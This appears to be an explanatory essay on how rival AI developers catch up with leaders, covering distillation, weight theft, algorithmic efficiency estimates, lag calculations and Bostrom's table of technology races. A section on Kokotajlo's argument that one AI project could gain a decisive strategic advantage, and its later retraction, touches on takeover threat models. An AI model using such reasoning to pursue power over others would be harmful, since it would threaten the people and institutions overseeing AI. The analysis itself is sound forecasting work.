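A follower that reads the leader's paper avoids repeating most of the failed experiments behind it. It still has to work out whatever the paper omits, as Leela Chess Zero's developers did with the part of the network that proposes moves. Language model developers now publish much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023.

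Knowledge can spread without published papers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists researchers gossiping or changing employers, and laboratories reconstructing methods from public information. Even knowing that something is possible can help rivals, because they then put more effort into doing it themselves.

Reusing code or weights takes a follower much further, since anyone who copies Stockfish starts at Stockfish's level. Meta let outsiders do the same with a language model when it released Llama 2's weights in July 2023. But followers who rely on openly released models get only what the leader chooses to release, and Meta later withheld its largest Llama 4 model. Theft could give a rival the leader's newest weights, and Pilz and colleagues expect competitors and governments to attempt it.

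A follower can also train a new model to imitate the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, which a follower doesn't have to repeat. Game developers have also used this approach, for instance to train Stockfish's small network on an existing engine's evaluations. DeepMind released only 210 games from AlphaZero's matches, which were far too few for this, since AlphaZero had trained on 44 million. By contrast, anyone who pays can get outputs from a closed language model, unless its owner cuts them off.

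Cheaper hardware helps rivals catch up mainly over long periods. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, the cost of a training run falls by three-quarters in four years but by only 12% in the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1.

Better algorithms usually cut training costs more than cheaper chips do. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold fall. Chip improvements at the rate above account for a factor of 4. Pilz and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms halved the required computation every nine months, which gives a factor of 40 over four years. The two factors together give a 160-fold fall, close to the actual one.

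### How much computation better algorithms save

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much less computation later systems needed to match an earlier one. In image recognition, the requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. The paper also gives figures for two games.

AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go with an eighth of the computation. Its whole training run used 4.4 times less than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

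saving = 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

Hernandez and Brown don't specify which AlphaGo Zero they mean. AlphaZero was about as strong as the version trained for three days and much weaker than the one trained for 40 days. If the 4.4 refers to the 40-day run, the estimated saving is too high.

The Dota 2 figure is the fivefold saving in computation that OpenAI's Rerun made over OpenAI Five within two months. Part of the saving came from training on a single version of the game, while Five had to adapt to changes about every two weeks. A fivefold saving every two months would compound to a factor of more than 15,000 in a year, so it isn't a normal rate of progress. Hernandez and Brown warn that both game figures come from single research groups over short periods.

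DeepMind and OpenAI were each repeating their own work, so neither figure measures how much a rival saved. KataGo is a better example because it passed a rival, ELF, with about a fiftieth of the GPU time. At equal prices, Ataraxos cost at least 375 times less to train than DeepNash, although the estimate for DeepNash is rough. That is about a sixfold reduction per year over 40 months. KataGo and Ataraxos both succeeded, so they probably overstate how much a typical follower saves.

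#### The estimate for language models

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, made a similar estimate for language models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses this method:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.
2. Find the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model.
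3. Fit a line to see how fast the required computation fell.
4. Repeat for other scores and average the rates.

The weighted average was a 57-fold saving a year, and the median was 16-fold. Earlier research had found a saving of about threefold a year, but it used data only up to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. After considering other evidence, MIRI's researcher settled on a 20-fold yearly saving, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

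Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. If the first model to reach a score uses far more computation than necessary, the next one appears to show great progress. Shah withdrew the objection after MIRI's researcher removed both models and still got an average of 44 and a median of 16.

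His other criticisms are stronger. The rates for single scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Developers of newer models may also have tuned them more closely to the benchmarks. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so running them uses up some of the computation saved in training. Shah still agreed that threefold was too low.

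DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. MIRI's researcher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's training computation, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Shah's forecast assumed that the index would behave regularly, but by April 2026 Artificial Analysis had made the tests so much harder that the best closed model scored only 60. To score the two forecasts, someone would have to run the new models on the old tests.

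Epoch AI's article on software progress also gives reasons to distrust trend lines fitted to a handful of models. Its author guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and attributes much of the fall to better training data. Some of that data comes from distillation, which can help a rival catch up only if it has access to a good model.

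These rates can be turned into lags. If a follower has less computing power than the leader but equally good algorithms, it has to wait until better algorithms make up the difference:

lag in years = log(leader's computation / follower's computation) / log(yearly saving)

| Yearly saving | Lag with a tenth of the leader's computation | Lag with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
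| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Open-weight models have been two to ten months behind the leader since the middle of 2024. That lag fits a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation if the computation needed for the same performance falls 20-fold or more each year. It also fits a follower with a third of the leader's computation if the computation needed falls tenfold each year, so the lag alone can't show which explanation is right.

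### Why efficiency also helps the leader

Pilz and colleagues explain why followers can keep reaching old levels without ever drawing level. In their model, a developer's performance depends on how much it spends on computation and how efficiently hardware and algorithms turn that money into performance:

performance = f(spending), where f rises over time

Greater efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the "access effect") and raises the level that each budget can reach (the "performance effect"). The developer with the largest budget therefore reaches new levels first, while others reach the levels it passed earlier.

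In a made-up example, a tenfold rise in either efficiency or spending adds 10 points. Efficiency rises tenfold a year, and the follower's spending stays at a tenth of the leader's initial budget.

| Year | Follower | Leader with constant spending | Leader that triples spending yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 65 |

If the leader's spending is constant, the follower stays one year and 10 points behind. If the leader triples its spending every year, both the gap and the lag grow. The follower matches the leader's 20 points after a year but needs two years to match the leader's 50. Large developers have raised their spending quickly. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million and that of GPT-4 at up to $100 million.

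A ceiling on performance reverses the outcome. If no system can score above 40, the leader with constant spending reaches 40 in year 2 and the follower reaches it in year 3. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves their accuracy by almost nothing. A leader that retires has the same effect as a ceiling, which is one reason followers could pass DeepMind's old programs in Go and chess.

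The simple version of the model assumes that all developers have equally efficient algorithms. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to have more efficient ones, because leaders hire the best researchers and keep their discoveries secret. Two findings support this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test. Some advances also save more computation at larger scales. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6 times less computation than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. But KataGo and Ataraxos show that a team with a small budget can find a better algorithm than the leader's, at least when the leader has stopped looking for one.

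### What happens to a lead when progress speeds up

If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in time stays constant. Kokotajlo (2019) applied this to AI in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of 3 years at 10 times the speed, or 0.3 years at 100 times, would then match a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution. He thought 30 years would have been enough for one country to defeat all the others, and he put the chance that a single AI project could gain this kind of advantage at 30% or more.

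The argument holds only if the lead lasts while progress speeds up. Kokotajlo thought it could, because the leading project would use everyone's published ideas and keep its own ideas secret. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew this step because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 50 a year, the lead is two years. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 500 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas amount to a lead of about ten weeks.

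He compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project relies only on its own ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

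Kokotajlo still believes that a given lead in time is worth more when progress is faster, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common, but he no longer thinks such a lead would probably last. The time by which open-weight language models lag behind the leading models has so far shown no clear trend, while the gap in points has recently grown. However, the estimates of the time lag are too uncertain to rule out a moderate fall.

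#### How common are three-year leads?

Kokotajlo also asked for examples, and ideally statistics, of companies or research projects about three years ahead of their nearest competitors. The answers in *How common is it for one entity to have a 3 year...* contain only anecdotes, so they can't show how common such leads are. People tend to remember famous leads and forget the many projects that never had one.

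Several of the examples are also not clearly leads. One person pointed out that NASA could be called 50 years ahead in sending people to the Moon, but that others had mostly stopped trying. It can be hard to tell whether a project is far ahead or whether nobody wants to follow it, and OpenAI Five has the same problem. Xerox's research centre PARC is a clearer case of a lead. In the 1970s it could afford to build a computer for each researcher, and it invented much of modern personal computing. It lost its advantage in equipment once mass production let anyone buy equally good machines.

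### Bostrom's table of technology races

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a more systematic reference class in a table of when countries first acquired strategically important technologies. The dates for four of these technologies show how long the second and third countries took to follow the first.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag of second | Lag of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
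| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | 7 years (Britain) |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months | 5 years (Britain) |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, early 1958 | 4 months | 8 years (France) |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month | 42 years (China) |

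These lags depend on definitions as much as those in games do. The first American astronaut did not go into orbit, so the United States was ten months behind if orbit is the test. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviets did not test a bomb comparable to the American design until November 1955, three years after the American test.

The second-place lags are a good comparison for a race between two well-funded rivals who both consider it urgent, such as the largest AI companies. They are less useful for Go and chess, where the followers included volunteers and hobbyists. Countries that came third usually had less money or less reason to hurry, so their lags are a better comparison for Stratego or Dota 2. Bostrom chose technologies that mattered to governments, so the table leaves out inventions that no rival tried to match. Even the second-place lags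 range from one month to four years, which is too wide to narrow a forecast much.
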